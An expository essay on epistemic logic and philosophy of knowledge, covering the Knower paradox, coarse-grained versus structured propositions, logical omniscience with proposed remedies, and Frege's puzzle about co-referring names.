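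Known factivity is no longer on the list, because closure now covers whatever the theory proves, and the theory contains factivity. Lines 1 to 4 prove ¬D within the theory, so the theory also proves that if it is raining or not raining, then ¬D. The knower knows the logical truth that it is raining or not raining, so by closure she knows ¬D, and D follows as before.

Montague was mainly interested in necessity. Quine had urged logicians to treat "necessarily" as a predicate of sentences, and Montague concluded that if they did, "virtually all of modal logic, even the weak system S1, must be sacrificed". He saw no such problem with treating it as an operator. Many logicians inferred that both knowledge and necessity must be treated as operators.

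Richmond Thomason extended the result to belief in 1980. Belief isn't factive, so he assumed instead that the believer, say Ann, trusts herself: for each sentence A, she believes that if she believes A, then A. He also assumed that when she believes something, she believes that she believes it, that she believes some basic arithmetic, and that she believes the logical consequences of her beliefs. Suppose D is equivalent to "Ann believes not-D". Ann believes that if she believes not-D, then not-D, so by the reasoning of lines 1 to 4 she believes not-D. She then believes that she believes not-D, which is equivalent to D, so she also believes D. Since anything follows from a contradiction, she believes every sentence.

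Thomason's theorem does not show that the theory itself is inconsistent, and its assumption of self-trust is easier to reject than factivity. If Ann already believes that the bridge is closed, she takes on no further risk of error by adding that if she believes it is closed, it is. But Thomason's assumption also covers sentences Ann doesn't believe. If she knows that she makes mistakes, she has no reason to think that the moon would be hollow if she came to believe it was.

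### Keeping sentences and restricting the rules

In 1986 Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque showed that treating knowledge as a predicate of sentences need not lead to contradiction. They took the standard logics in which knowledge is an operator and translated their formulas into a language with a knowledge predicate, so that KA became K⌜A⌝. They asserted factivity and the other principles only for sentences that translate some formula of the original logic. The sentence D refers to its own negation by a calculation with numbers, which no operator formula does, so line 2 is not an instance of factivity in their system and the derivation can't start.

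This shows that the usual lesson from Montague's theorem was too strong. But D still belongs to the language, and the system doesn't include the principle that if Ann knows not-D, then not-D. A sententialist who thinks that knowledge is factive by its nature will want to know why this sentence should be an exception. Avoiding a contradiction is a reason to leave the principle out of a formal system, but it doesn't explain how Ann could know not-D if D is true.

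Other logicians, including Tyler Burge and C. Anthony Anderson, divide knowledge into levels. In a simple version, first-level knowledge applies only to sentences without a knowledge predicate, second-level knowledge applies to sentences about first-level knowledge, and so on. D would have to apply a knowledge predicate to a sentence containing that same predicate, which the rules forbid. The drawback is that "everything Ann knows" then has no single meaning, because it covers what she knows at some level and always leaves out a higher one.

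Jerzak keeps all three assumptions and changes the logic. He starts from the logic K3, in which a sentence has the value 1, ½ or 0. The value of "not A" is 1 minus the value of A, an "and" sentence takes the lower value of its parts, and an "or" sentence takes the higher. An argument is valid if its conclusion has the value 1 whenever all its premises do. In K3, a sentence that leads to a contradiction need not be false, because its value might be ½.

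Jerzak combines this logic with a theory of truth that Saul Kripke and Hartry Field developed. The theory has its own conditional for stating principles such as factivity, and with that conditional "if D, then not-D" can hold when D has the value ½, so line 4 doesn't follow from line 3. Where every sentence has the value 1 or 0, K3's "and", "or" and "not" behave as they do in ordinary logic.

The drawback is that we can no longer assert of every sentence that Ann either knows it or doesn't. Jerzak thinks this is acceptable for everyday talk about knowledge, but he is less sure about mathematics. A number names a sentence only indirectly, and a rational person might know that knowledge is factive without knowing an instance stated in terms of such a number. His construction also commits him to an answer to the hard question of whether there are mathematical truths that we could never prove,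 even in principle. Jerzak's best argument is that the Knower and the Liar have the same structure, so we should expect to solve them in the same way. Anyone who already solves the Liar by changing the logic has little more to give up in order to solve the Knower.

### Do operators escape?

If knowledge is an operator, line 1 becomes D ↔ K¬D, and ordinary operator languages provide no way to construct such a D. But if we add this biconditional as an axiom, the remaining lines follow as before, without any names of sentences. Perlis (1986), in *Self-Reference, Knowledge, Belief, and Modality*, argues similarly that the usual operator treatments are no safer than predicate treatments once they allow self-reference. He also holds that consistent predicate treatments are possible, especially for knowledge and belief.

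A defender of operators can answer that nobody is forced to add the axiom. In *Operators in the Paradox of the Knower* (1993), Grim therefore builds a system in which such a sentence can be constructed. He uses sentences as codes instead of numbers. He lists the language's sentences and all its formulas, and lets the nth sentence encode the nth formula. His operator K attaches to a sentence, as an operator should, but he reads the result as a claim about the formula that the sentence encodes. With suitable axioms for the coding, he proves a version of the diagonal lemma and derives the paradox.

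Grim's operator treats sentences as names, so it may seem to be a predicate after all. He grants that there is something to this, but then the difference between predicates and operators can't simply be that predicates attach to names and operators to sentences. He also points out that his result is limited, because even in his system an ordinary operator, which attaches to A rather than to the code for A, can satisfy the same principles without contradiction. Grim concludes that the paradox comes from a language's expressive power rather than its grammar. It arises when the language is expressive enough for a claim about knowledge to apply, through some code, to itself.

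### Schwarz's argument for coarse-grained propositions

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz agrees that grammar is not what matters. In *Variations on a Montagovian theme* (2013), he argues that the kind of thing we know matters instead, and that the paradox disappears if the objects of knowledge are coarse-grained propositions. A coarse-grained proposition is a set of possible worlds, or complete ways things could be, and it is true in exactly the worlds in that set.

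This helps because no proposition D is true in exactly the worlds where Ann knows its negation. If there were one, Ann would know not-D in any world where D is true, so not-D would be true there as well, which is impossible. D would therefore be true in no world, and not-D would be true in every world. A proposition that is true in every world follows from anything, so by closure Ann would know not-D in any world where she knows anything at all. But then D would be true in those worlds, which contradicts the result that it is true in none.

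This proof that something does not exist is no more paradoxical than the proof that no village has a barber who shaves exactly the villagers who don't shave themselves. With sentences, we can't conclude that D doesn't exist, because arithmetic proves that it does. Even if we treat knowledge as a predicate, by giving names to sets of worlds and attaching "Ann knows" to the names, no set has the properties that D would need.

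Grim had already argued in 1988 that turning to propositions doesn't help, using what he calls the Strengthened Knower. Let K\*⌜A⌝ mean that the sentence A expresses a proposition and Ann knows that proposition. K\* is a predicate of sentences, so the diagonal lemma provides a sentence U that is equivalent to K\*⌜¬U⌝. The three assumptions seem as reasonable for K\* as they were for K, and they again lead to a contradiction. The propositionalist might answer that ¬U expresses no proposition. But then ¬U does not express a proposition that Ann knows, which is equivalent to ¬U itself. The propositionalist would therefore be using ¬U to state her view while denying that it expresses a proposition.

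Schwarz, in *Paradoxes for "expresses the proposition*", a blog post of 2011 and the discussion below it, accepts that the contradiction follows but denies that knowledge is to blame. The word "expresses" causes trouble without any help from knowledge. His example is:

E: E expresses the empty set.

The empty set of worlds is the proposition that is true in no world. If E is true, the proposition it expresses is true in the actual world, so E does not express the empty set, and E is false. E therefore can't be true. We have proved this without relying on any contingent fact, so not-E is true in every world and E is true in none. But then E expresses the empty set, so E is true.

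Schwarz's reply seems right as far as knowledge is concerned. The propositionalist can assert factivity and closure of every proposition, but she has to restrict her theory of how sentences express propositions. Grim himself notes that dividing "expresses" into levels would stop the Strengthened Knower, and that it would be convenient to do this once rather than divide truth, knowledge and belief separately. The sententialist can say that she has a problem with language too, since the Liar arises for any theory on which sentences are true or false. But unlike the propositionalist, she also has to restrict the laws of knowledge or change the logic in which she states them.

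The argument supports only coarse-grained propositions, and Bjerring and Schwarz report in *Granularity problems* that critics often find these too coarse. If propositions have parts arranged much as words are in a sentence, it may be possible to construct one that is about itself. Structured propositions also face the Russell–Myhill paradox, a separate difficulty about how many of them there are.

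### Paradoxes about propositions themselves

In 1961 Arthur Prior found a puzzle that does not involve sentences. Suppose Ann thinks at six o'clock that everything she thinks at six is false. If that thought were true, it would be false, since it is one of the things she thinks at six. So it is false, and something else she thinks at six must be true, which means this can't be her only thought at six. The proof uses only elementary logic and the rule that what holds for every proposition holds for any particular one, so it also applies to coarse-grained propositions.

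Similar reasoning applies to knowledge. Let P be the proposition that Ann knows nothing she thinks at six, and suppose P is the only thing she thinks then. If she knew P, it would be true, and so she would not know it. Hence she doesn't know P, and since she thinks nothing else at six, P is true. Bob can work this out if he knows what Ann is thinking. But Ann can't know at six that P is her only thought, because by closure she would then know P. It is odd, though not contradictory, that under the laws of knowledge an ideal reasoner can't know this simple fact about her own mind.

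Prior also noticed a stranger consequence. He imagined saying that what he was saying was false if and only if what Alfred Tarski said next was true. If each man says exactly one thing, elementary logic implies that whatever Tarski says next is false. Yet Tarski could surely say next that snow is white. In the discussion with Schwarz, one commenter grants that possible-worlds propositions don't lead to contradiction here but thinks the main question remains, which is why people can't have thoughts they seem perfectly able to have. Another suggests that having a certain thought is different from being in a certain internal state, just as saying something is different from uttering certain words. Tarski could then utter "Snow is white" as usual, and logic would limit only which proposition he or Prior had expressed.

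Kaplan later found a problem specifically for the view that propositions are sets of worlds. It seems that for any proposition, Ann could be thinking that proposition and nothing else at six. There would then have to be a different world for each proposition. But there are always more sets of worlds than worlds. Three worlds, for example, form eight sets, and Georg Cantor proved that the sets outnumber the members for infinite collections too. One proposition that Ann could not be thinking alone at six is L, the set of worlds in which she thinks exactly one proposition at six and that proposition is false. If she thought only L in some world, L would be true in that world if and only if it were false there.

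David Lewis replied in 1986 to an earlier version of the problem by denying that every set of worlds can be the content of a thought. On his view, what someone thinks depends on how her internal states are connected with what she perceives and does, and for most sets of worlds, no possible pattern of perception and action would give a thought that content. His reply removes the contradiction, since no world need contain a thinker whose only thought is L. It also means that there can be propositions that no one could believe or know, even in principle, so a theory of knowledge must explain which propositions a thinker can believe or know.

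## Knowledge as the ruling out of possible worlds

Coarse-grained propositions, which are sets of possible worlds, avoid the Knower paradox, but they must also give a good account of ordinary knowledge. The proposition that the bridge is closed, for example, is the set of all worlds in which the bridge is closed. Before Ann reads the notice, she can't tell whether she lives in one of those worlds or in one where the bridge is open. The notice lets her rule out the worlds where the bridge is open, and on this view, coming to know the proposition consists in ruling them out.

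In *Direct and Indirect Belief*, Brown (1992) gives a short argument for treating propositions as sets of possible situations. What a person believes is true or false, and would also have been true or false if things had been different. The object of a belief must therefore at least determine, for each possible situation, whether it is true there. The simplest hypothesis is that there is nothing more to it, and then we might as well identify it with the set of situations in which it is true. This requirement is only a minimum, and structured propositions also meet it. Robert Stalnaker, who has done most to defend coarse-grained propositions, starts from the idea that to represent the world is to distinguish between possibilities.

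### Hintikka's definition

In *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), the logician Jaakko Hintikka turned this idea into a definition:

S knows p in world w if and only if p is true in every world compatible with what S knows in w.

The word "knows" appears on both sides, so the definition can't explain knowledge to someone who lacks the concept. Soysal, in *A Metalinguistic and Computational Approach to the Problem of Mathematical Omniscience*, treats it instead as linking each thing a person knows to her total information, which is the set of worlds that might, for all she knows, be her own. If E(w) is that set for Ann in world w, the definition becomes:

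K(*a*, *p*) is true in w if and only if E(w) ⊆ *p*

The symbol ⊆ means that every member of E(w) is also a member of *p*. Everything Ann knows in w is true in w, so w is compatible with what she knows and belongs to E(w). Any proposition that contains all of E(w) therefore contains w and is true in her world, as factivity requires. The definition of belief has the same form but uses the worlds compatible with what she believes, which may not include her own.

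Epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge, grew out of this definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic*, the field dealt almost exclusively with knowledge of propositions until fairly recently.

### Three switches

Suppose a room contains three switches, each on or off, and we ignore everything else. There are then 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible worlds. Let 101 be the world in which the first and third switches are on and the second is off. Every set of worlds is a proposition, and each world is either in a given set or not, so there are 2⁸ = 256 propositions. These include the set of all eight worlds, which is true however the switches are set, and the empty set, which is never true.

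All three switches are on, but Ann hasn't looked. All eight worlds are compatible with what she knows, so she knows only the proposition that contains all of them. She then sees that the first switch is on, which leaves 111, 110, 101 and 100. She now knows a proposition if and only if it contains all four of these worlds. Such a proposition may include or exclude each of the other four, so she knows 2⁴ = 16 propositions. When she sees that the second switch is on, only 111 and 110 remain. A proposition she knows may now include or exclude each of the other six, so she knows 2⁶ = 64.

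| What Ann has seen | Worlds left | Propositions known |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 1 |
| The first switch | 4 | 16 |
| The first and second | 2 | 64 |
| All three | 1 | 128 |

The last row covers half of the 256 propositions, because for every proposition either it or its negation is true in world 111.

After looking only at the first switch, Ann already knows that the first or the third switch is on. That proposition contains six worlds (111, 110, 101, 100, 011 and 001), including all four she has left. She need not have thought about the third switch. In general, *p* entails *q* when every world in *p* is also in *q*. If all the worlds Ann has left are in *p*, they are also in *q*, so she knows *q* whenever she knows *p*. If she knows both *p* and *q*, all the worlds she has left are in both, so she also knows anything that *p* and *q* together entail. She doesn't have to infer anything.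 This seems harmless with three switches, because anyone could survey the eight worlds.

The example can also make propositions look coarser than they are. If Ann looks at the first switch in all eight worlds, then she knows that it is on in every world where it is on. "The first switch is on" and "Ann knows that the first switch is on" are therefore true in the same four worlds. A larger model would include worlds in which the switch is on but Ann doesn't look, and in those worlds the first claim would be true and the second false. On the coarse-grained view, two claims express the same proposition only if they are true in exactly the same possible worlds, including those the example leaves out.

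### Stalnaker's account of belief

Stalnaker (1984) argues in *Inquiry* that treating propositions as sets of possible worlds follows naturally from what belief is. He wanted to explain, without relying on unexplained notions such as meaning, how a physical creature can represent the world. Stanley, in *“Assertion” and Intentionality*, sets out the account and illustrates half of it with tree rings. Under good conditions, a tree has forty rings only if it is forty years old, and it has them because it is that old. The rings therefore indicate the tree's age, although nobody wrote them and they mean nothing in any language. Stalnaker proposes that a belief indicates something in the same way.

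But trees don't have beliefs about their age. The other half of the account concerns action, and it explains belief and desire together. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. With both halves in place, Ann believes that *p* if and only if:

1. she is in a state that, under normal conditions, would carry the information that *p*; and
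2. she tends to do what would get her the things she wants if *p* and her other beliefs were true.

When Ann reads the notice, she enters a state that she would normally be in only if the bridge were closed. Because she wants to cross the river, this state leads her to turn the car round and look for the ferry. If someone left the notice up after the bridge reopened, conditions are not normal and her belief is false. Knowledge is stricter than belief because, as Soysal explains Stalnaker's view, Ann's state must actually carry the information and she must be able to make her actions depend on it.

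Neither condition mentions a sentence, and Stalnaker argues that neither requires propositions more fine-grained than sets of worlds. If *p* and *q* are true in the same worlds, a state that occurs only when *p* is true also occurs only when *q* is true, so it indicates both. Explaining action depends on which possibilities a person distinguishes, not on the form in which she represents them. Two people who represent the same possibilities in different ways can therefore have the same beliefs.

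Stanley notes that the argument from indication seems to presuppose that facts are as coarse-grained as the propositions it is meant to support. Soysal reports that Stalnaker acknowledged in 2010 that his account of belief entails neither coarse-grained propositions nor Hintikka's definition. She adds that if we assume coarse-grained propositions, the account does imply that people believe all the consequences of what they believe. Stalnaker's theory therefore gives us a reason to adopt coarse-grained propositions but doesn't prove that they are what we believe.

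### Animals and maps

Stalnaker (2012), in *The Problem of Deduction*, holds that one pattern of belief and desire explains the behaviour of dogs, small children and researchers. This helps with Stich's dog Fido, who has a belief about a buried bone but knows so little about bones that no that-clause seemed to report it. On Stalnaker's account, the words "there is a bone buried here" pick out a set of worlds, and Fido's state can divide the worlds in the same way even if he has no concept that works like our word "bone". *Thoughts Animals Can Think* argues that animal belief is far more plausible on this kind of theory than on theories that give propositions the structure of sentences.

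But Stich also pointed out that a plastic bone with the right flavour would fool Fido. Whether Fido's state indicates a bone, or only something that smells like one, depends on whether such fakes occur under normal conditions. Stalnaker (1990), in *Mental Content and Linguistic Form*, says that scientists must find out which conditions are normal for a given creature. That question is at least about Fido's life and surroundings rather than about which English words describe his state, though research may not give it a single answer.

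The same article gives the example of Angus, who says when asked that Edinburgh is closer to Liverpool than to London, and who plans his journeys accordingly. Suppose he stores this information in a mental map. No part of the map corresponds to the words "closer to … than to …", and he finds the answer by comparing distances. If a belief report described how he stores the information, the report "Angus believes that Edinburgh is closer to Liverpool than to London" would be false, but Stalnaker thinks it is obviously true. He grants that people may store some information in internal sentences, but he denies that ordinary belief reports describe how information is stored.

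Maps also make it seem natural that consequences don't have to be added separately. Placing a city correctly on a map fixes its distance from every other city on it, so the mapmaker doesn't have to write down each distance.

### Logical omniscience

The result is much less natural for people. By Hintikka's definition, Ann knows everything that follows from what she knows, an unwanted result that philosophers call logical omniscience. A first-year student can know the axioms of arithmetic without knowing Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *x*ⁿ + *y*ⁿ = *z*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Yet the theorem is true in every world in which the axioms are true.

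Giving up Hintikka's definition is not enough to avoid the problem. Speaks (2007), in *Stalnaker's theory of belief ascriptions*, derives it from coarse-grained propositions and one principle about belief:

1. Suppose *p* entails *q*. Then *p* and the conjunction "*p* and *q*" are true in the same worlds, so they are the same proposition.
2. So anyone who believes *p* believes that *p* and *q*.
3. Anyone who believes that *p* and *q* believes *q*.
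4. So anyone who believes *p* believes *q*.

Someone might reject step 3, though that would be strange, but a sharper form of the problem doesn't need it. Every mathematical truth, including 2 + 2 = 4, is true in every possible world, so each is the set of all worlds. There is therefore only one necessary proposition, and whoever knows that 2 + 2 = 4 knows every theorem, including those that nobody has yet proved.

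False mathematical beliefs cause similar trouble. Every mathematical falsehood is the empty set of worlds, which entails everything, so anyone who believed one would believe every proposition. *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience* (Bjerring and Tang 2023) reports Hartry Field's example of two untrained people with beliefs that can't be true. One thinks he can trisect a sixty-degree angle with ruler and compass, and reaches for a compass. The other thinks a certain map needs more than four colours, and reaches for coloured pencils. If belief explains action, as Stalnaker says it does, it is hard to see how they could believe the same thing.

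Richmond Thomason (2016) thinks that mathematical examples put any solution in terms of possible worlds "out of the question". Stalnaker argued in *Inquiry* that he had an argument for coarse-grained propositions as well as examples that seemed to refute them, and that it wasn't clear which to give up. He therefore looked for another explanation of the examples. Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, a blog post of 2026, adds that we never simply observe that someone lacks belief in a necessary truth. We observe that people say "I don't know the 12th digit of pi", accuse a cashier of giving the wrong change after miscounting it themselves, and make stupid moves at chess. A theory has to explain this behaviour, but it might do so without implying that these people fail to know a necessary truth.

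### Knowledge about sentences

Stalnaker's main reply is that people who seem ignorant of a mathematical truth are really ignorant of something about a sentence. Suppose Ola seems not to know that 5,801 is prime. She does know this proposition, since it is the set of all worlds, but she doesn't know that the sentence "5,801 is prime" expresses it. That fact is contingent, because the words could have meant something else, so she can fail to know it even if propositions are coarse-grained. On this view, some knowledge is about sentences, but the objects of knowledge are still sets of worlds.

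Some cases clearly work like this. Schwarz imagines walking around in a T-shirt and saying "I don't know if it's warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit". He knows that it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius, which equals 50 degrees Fahrenheit, and is unsure only about the Fahrenheit scale.

But arithmetic doesn't seem to be about words. The ancient Greeks knew that the square root of two is irrational without knowing any English. Stalnaker replies that they may have had parallel knowledge about sentences of their own with the same structure as ours. He also describes English speakers who count in base eight, so that their "ten" means eight and their "one hundred" means sixty-four. A child who speaks this way finds it obvious that "twenty-six times one hundred equals twenty-six hundred". In our notation, the sentence means that 22 × 64 = 1,408. It would be misleading to say that the child believes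 that twenty-two times sixty-four is fourteen hundred and eight, because what he finds obvious depends on his notation. The example shows that notation affects some arithmetical beliefs, but not that arithmetical beliefs are always about notation.

Speaks raises a more serious objection. Someone who understands the sentence that states Fermat's theorem presumably knows that it means that no positive whole numbers satisfy the equation. Because the theorem is a necessary truth, the sentence's having that meaning entails that it is true. So if people know the consequences of what they know, everyone who understands the sentence knows that it is true. According to Soysal, Stalnaker's defenders should deny that understanding the sentence involves knowing which proposition it expresses. At best, the speaker knows that the sentence "'S' means that S" is true. This reply is consistent, but it implies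 that a mathematician who speaks perfect English doesn't fully know what her own conjectures mean.

Stalnaker saw that the problem comes back even then. Suppose Ola knows that each axiom of some system expresses a necessary truth, and that the rules of inference lead only from sentences that express necessary truths to others that do. The rules lead from the axioms to each theorem of the system, and this is a necessary truth about strings of symbols, so Ola knows it too. It follows from what she knows that each theorem expresses a necessary truth, so by Hintikka's definition she knows this of every theorem.

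### Belief divided into fragments

To block this result, Stalnaker proposed that a person can be in several belief states at once, each of which guides her in different situations. David Lewis reported that he once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. No possible world fits all three beliefs, but Lewis didn't believe everything, because he never used all three at once.

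Suppose one of Ann's fragments contains the information that the first switch is on, and another the information that the second is on. Each fragment leaves four worlds and gives her 16 propositions. The fragments share four of these, so she knows 28 in all. Combining the fragments would leave two worlds and give her 64 propositions. The 36 new ones include the proposition that both switches are on. According to Stalnaker, deduction achieves this kind of combining.

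Fragments don't solve the sharper problem by themselves, because the set of all worlds includes every world a fragment leaves open. Stalnaker therefore still needs his claim about sentences. Bjerring and Tang accept that claim and the existence of fragments for the sake of argument, and show that omniscience returns within each fragment. If a fragment contains two premises and a few simple rules, the person knows, in that fragment, every sentence that can be derived from them, however long the derivation. Even two premises, with rules for "not" and "if", are enough to derive enormously complex sentences.

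Stalnaker could answer that no fragment ever holds even two premises and a rule together. But people plainly do combine a few simple claims, and a theory that allows fragments this small gives no reason to expect that. For example, someone who accepts "Rome is hot" and "If Rome is hot, there are many fountains in Rome" will normally accept that there are many fountains in Rome. Bjerring and Tang also consider the reply that a person may know a rule in general but fail to recognize an instance of it. This happens with real students, but which strings of symbols are instances of a rule is a matter of necessity, so on the possible-worlds view anyone who knows the general rule already knows every instance.

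Soysal gives an example in which talk of fragments seems out of place. Ola writes down all the axioms and rules and tries to prove a sentence. She has one task and all the information in front of her, but she still doesn't know whether the sentence is a theorem. Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo describe a case of real fragmentation. Someone who can spell "dreamt" may be unable to think of an English word that ends in "mt" for a crossword, although she would at once agree that "dreamt" does. She has the information for spelling the word but not for solving the crossword, whereas Ola has her axioms for the task at hand.

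### Awareness and computation

Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern proposed in the 1980s that each thinker has a set of sentences, called her awareness set, in addition to her set of worlds. She explicitly knows a sentence if and only if it is true in every world she has not ruled out and belongs to her awareness set. If Ann is aware of "The first switch is on" but not of "The first or the third switch is on", she explicitly knows the first sentence but not the second.

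This works only if being aware of a sentence means more than having it in mind. Many mathematicians have thought for years about Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. If the conjecture is true, it is true in every world, so they would already know it explicitly. To avoid this, we could say that a person becomes aware of a sentence in the relevant sense only when she has worked out that it is true. But then we are explaining what she knows entirely by her awareness set, and the logic includes no account of how a sentence gets into that set.

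In 1994 Halpern and colleagues gave a more informative answer by replacing the awareness set with an algorithm. The thinker's algorithm takes a sentence and outputs "Yes", "No" or "?", and she knows the sentence if the output is "Yes". Soysal combines this with Stalnaker's claim about sentences. On her first version, Ola knows that a mathematical sentence expresses the necessary proposition if and only if she has that information and also has an algorithm that would reliably output "True" if someone asked her about the sentence, within certain limits on time, effort and other resources. If Ola knows the axioms but has no quick way to find the proof, she doesn't know the theorem. Someone who can multiply and someone who has memorized the answer may both know that 197 × 49 = 9,653, though they use different algorithms.

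On this view, Hintikka's definition describes the information a person has rather than her knowledge, which also requires that she be able to access that information. The change fits many failures outside mathematics. Holmes and Watson have the same evidence, but only Holmes can use it to work out who committed the crime. Schwarz gives a chess example in which he makes a move that lets his opponent checkmate him in two moves. He knew where each piece was and how each could move, so a friend who explained the danger would tell him nothing new. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* argues that such limits can come from the way a mind processes its representations, even if all its beliefs belong to a single state.

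Schwarz thinks a good theory would describe how people store and retrieve information without depending on the details of their brains, but he is not sure such a theory is possible. Soysal's limit on resources illustrates the difficulty, because an answer that takes a second to work out counts as known and one that takes a month doesn't, yet the theory sets no boundary between them. Soysal suggests the boundary may vary with the situation in which we say what someone knows.

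### Impossible worlds

Another reply keeps the form of Hintikka's definition but adds impossible worlds to the possible ones, such as worlds in which 5,801 is not prime, or in which the first switch is on but "the first or the third switch is on" is false. If a world of the second kind is compatible with what Ann knows, she can know that the first switch is on without knowing that the first or the third is. Mathematical truths also become different propositions, because they are false in different impossible worlds.

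It is hard to say which impossible worlds there are. If every set of sentences counts as a world, any two sentences express different propositions. Schwarz, in *Coarse-grained meanings and impossible worlds*, argues that these propositions are then merely sentences in disguise. The content of the French sentence "il pleut" would be the set of all sets of sentences that contain "il pleut". A visitor to Paris could know this and still not know whether to take an umbrella. Possible worlds were supposed to link what Ann knows to the bridge and the weather, but sets of sentences don't provide that link.

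If we instead allow only impossible worlds without obvious contradictions, in which every simple inference still works, then every provable theorem is true in all of them. Bjerring and Schwarz pointed out in 2017 that long proofs consist of simple steps. If the simple consequences of what is true in a world are also true there, so are the consequences of those consequences, and so on to the end of any proof. An impossible world where a provable theorem is false must therefore break some simple rule.

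In the chess example, it is also hard to say what the relevant impossible world would be like. Schwarz thought his move was safe. In a world where it was safe, either the bishop couldn't make its attacking move, the attack didn't matter, or one of his replies would have saved him. He had none of these in mind and would have rejected each if asked.

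## Finer propositions and the problem of two names for one thing

Mathematical truths are not the only ones that sets of possible worlds fail to tell apart. The planet Venus appears at some times of year in the evening and at others before dawn. Ancient observers called it Hesperus in the evening and Phosphorus in the morning, and did not realize that they were naming one body. Suppose Ann has learned both names and makes the same mistake. She knows that Hesperus is Hesperus, but she seems not to know that Hesperus is Phosphorus. Gottlob Frege raised this difficulty in 1892, and philosophers call it Frege's puzzle. It consists of five claims that cannot all be true:

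1. Hesperus is Phosphorus.
2. Ann knows that Hesperus is Hesperus.
3. Ann does not know that Hesperus is Phosphorus.
4. If two names name the same thing, replacing one with the other in a sentence does not change the proposition it expresses.
5. "S knows that p" is true if and only if S stands in the knowing relation to the proposition that "that p" designates.

Claims 1 and 4 imply that "Hesperus is Hesperus" and "Hesperus is Phosphorus" express the same proposition. Claims 2 and 5 imply that Ann stands in the knowing relation to that proposition, so she knows that Hesperus is Phosphorus, which contradicts claim 3.

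Nobody wants to deny the astronomy or claim 2. Frege rejects claim 4, which comes from John Stuart Mill's view that a name does nothing but refer to its bearer. Nathan Salmon keeps Mill's view and rejects claim 3. Mark Crimmins and John Perry reject claim 5, the relational analysis.

Defenders of coarse-grained propositions can't easily reject claim 4. Many philosophers once thought that "Hesperus is Phosphorus" was true in some possible worlds and false in others, because astronomers had to discover it. *A Puzzle About Belief* (Kripke 1979) repeats Kripke's earlier argument that this view confuses what people could find out with what could have been the case. Hesperus and Phosphorus are one planet, and there is no possible situation in which that planet is not itself. The sentence is therefore true in every world and expresses the same coarse-grained proposition as "2 + 2 = 4". Sets of worlds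 can still describe part of Ann's ignorance, since she hasn't ruled out worlds in which one planet shines in the evening and another in the morning. But Hesperus is Phosphorus in those worlds too, so her failure to rule them out does not make claim 3 true.

### Propositions with parts

A structured proposition has parts in a definite order. The propositions that John loves Mary and that Mary loves John have the same parts in different orders. The proposition that 2 + 2 = 4 has different parts from Fermat's Last Theorem, so a student can know one and not the other, although both are true in every world. Logical omniscience therefore no longer follows from the nature of propositions.

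In 1903 Bertrand Russell took the parts of a proposition to be the things it is about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Russell's Paradox* gives the example of the proposition that John Lennon was a member of the Beatles, which on Russell's view contains Lennon himself. Replacing him with Paul McCartney produces a different proposition. Frege took the parts to be senses. An expression's sense is, roughly, the way it presents what it refers to, so "the evening star" and "the morning star" have different senses although they refer to the same planet.

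If we write the parts of a proposition between angle brackets, Russell's kind of proposition gives both of Ann's sentences the same content:

⟨identity; Venus, Venus⟩

On Frege's view the contents are different:

"Hesperus is Hesperus": ⟨identity; the evening sense, the evening sense⟩

"Hesperus is Phosphorus": ⟨identity; the evening sense, the morning sense⟩

Here "identity" also stands for a sense. Ann can know the first of these propositions without knowing the second. Frege added that the words after "knows that" refer to their usual senses rather than their usual referents. In a report of what Ann knows, the two names therefore refer to different senses, so we have no reason to expect swapping them to preserve truth.

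It is hard to say what the sense of a name is. Like most philosophers, Kripke understands the sense of "Aristotle" as the properties a speaker would give in answer to "Who is Aristotle?" One speaker might say that he taught Alexander the Great, and another that he was the philosopher from Stagira who studied with Plato. Frege accepted that these two speakers use the name in different senses. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" suit his theory unusually well, because everyone learns the first as the name of a body seen in the evening and the second as the name of a body seen in the morning. English speakers don't agree on any such difference between "Cicero" and "Tully", two names for the same Roman orator.

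If senses vary from speaker to speaker, so do propositions. "Cicero is Tully" expresses a trivial truth for someone who identifies both Cicero and Tully as the author of *De Fato*, but a historical discovery for someone who identifies Cicero by one of his deeds and Tully by another. Kripke points out that the sentence then doesn't express a single fact that some English speakers know and others don't.

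He also argues that differences in description don't explain the puzzle. Many people know of Richard Feynman and Murray Gell-Mann only as leading physicists. They associate the same description with each name, yet they can wonder whether the names belong to one man or two. A Fregean could say that a sense need not be a description, and that a person has two senses whenever she could wonder in this way. This would separate Ann's propositions as finely as needed, but it would no longer be clear when Bob's sense for "Feynman" is the same as hers.

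### Salmon's guises

Russell avoided Frege's puzzle by treating ordinary names as disguised descriptions, so that Venus itself is not part of what Ann's sentences express. In *Illogical Belief*, Salmon (1989) applies Russell's kind of proposition to ordinary names. He considers Lois Lane, who thinks her dull colleague Clark Kent and the hero Superman are two different men, and accepts the consequence that she believes that Clark Kent is Superman. On his view, this is the proposition that a certain man is himself, which she accepts whenever someone puts it to her as "Superman is Superman".

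Salmon explains her mistake by adding guises, which are ways in which a person may take a proposition. Write BEL(*a*, *p*, *x*) for "*a* agrees to *p* when taking it under guise *x*". His account of belief is then:

*a* believes *p* if and only if BEL(*a*, *p*, *x*) holds for at least one guise *x* under which *a* is acquainted with *p*

A person withholds belief from *p*, in Salmon's sense, if she is familiar with *p* under some guise and does not agree to it under that guise. Because the guises can differ, someone can believe a proposition and withhold belief from it at the same time. Lois agrees to the proposition that Superman is Superman when she takes it as "Superman is Superman", but not when she takes it as "Clark Kent is Superman". She even believes that Superman is not Superman, since she agrees to that proposition when she takes it as "Clark Kent is not Superman". She is not irrational,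 because the ways she takes the two propositions don't reveal that they conflict.

Salmon admits that nobody talks this way. We say that Lois does not realize that Clark Kent is Superman, and on his theory this claim is false. He suggests that speakers sometimes confuse it with the true claim that she does not realize that the sentence "Clark Kent is Superman" is true. They may also notice that she withholds belief and wrongly infer that she has no belief. Most importantly, he suggests that we use such reports to convey how a person takes a proposition, although this is not part of their literal meaning.

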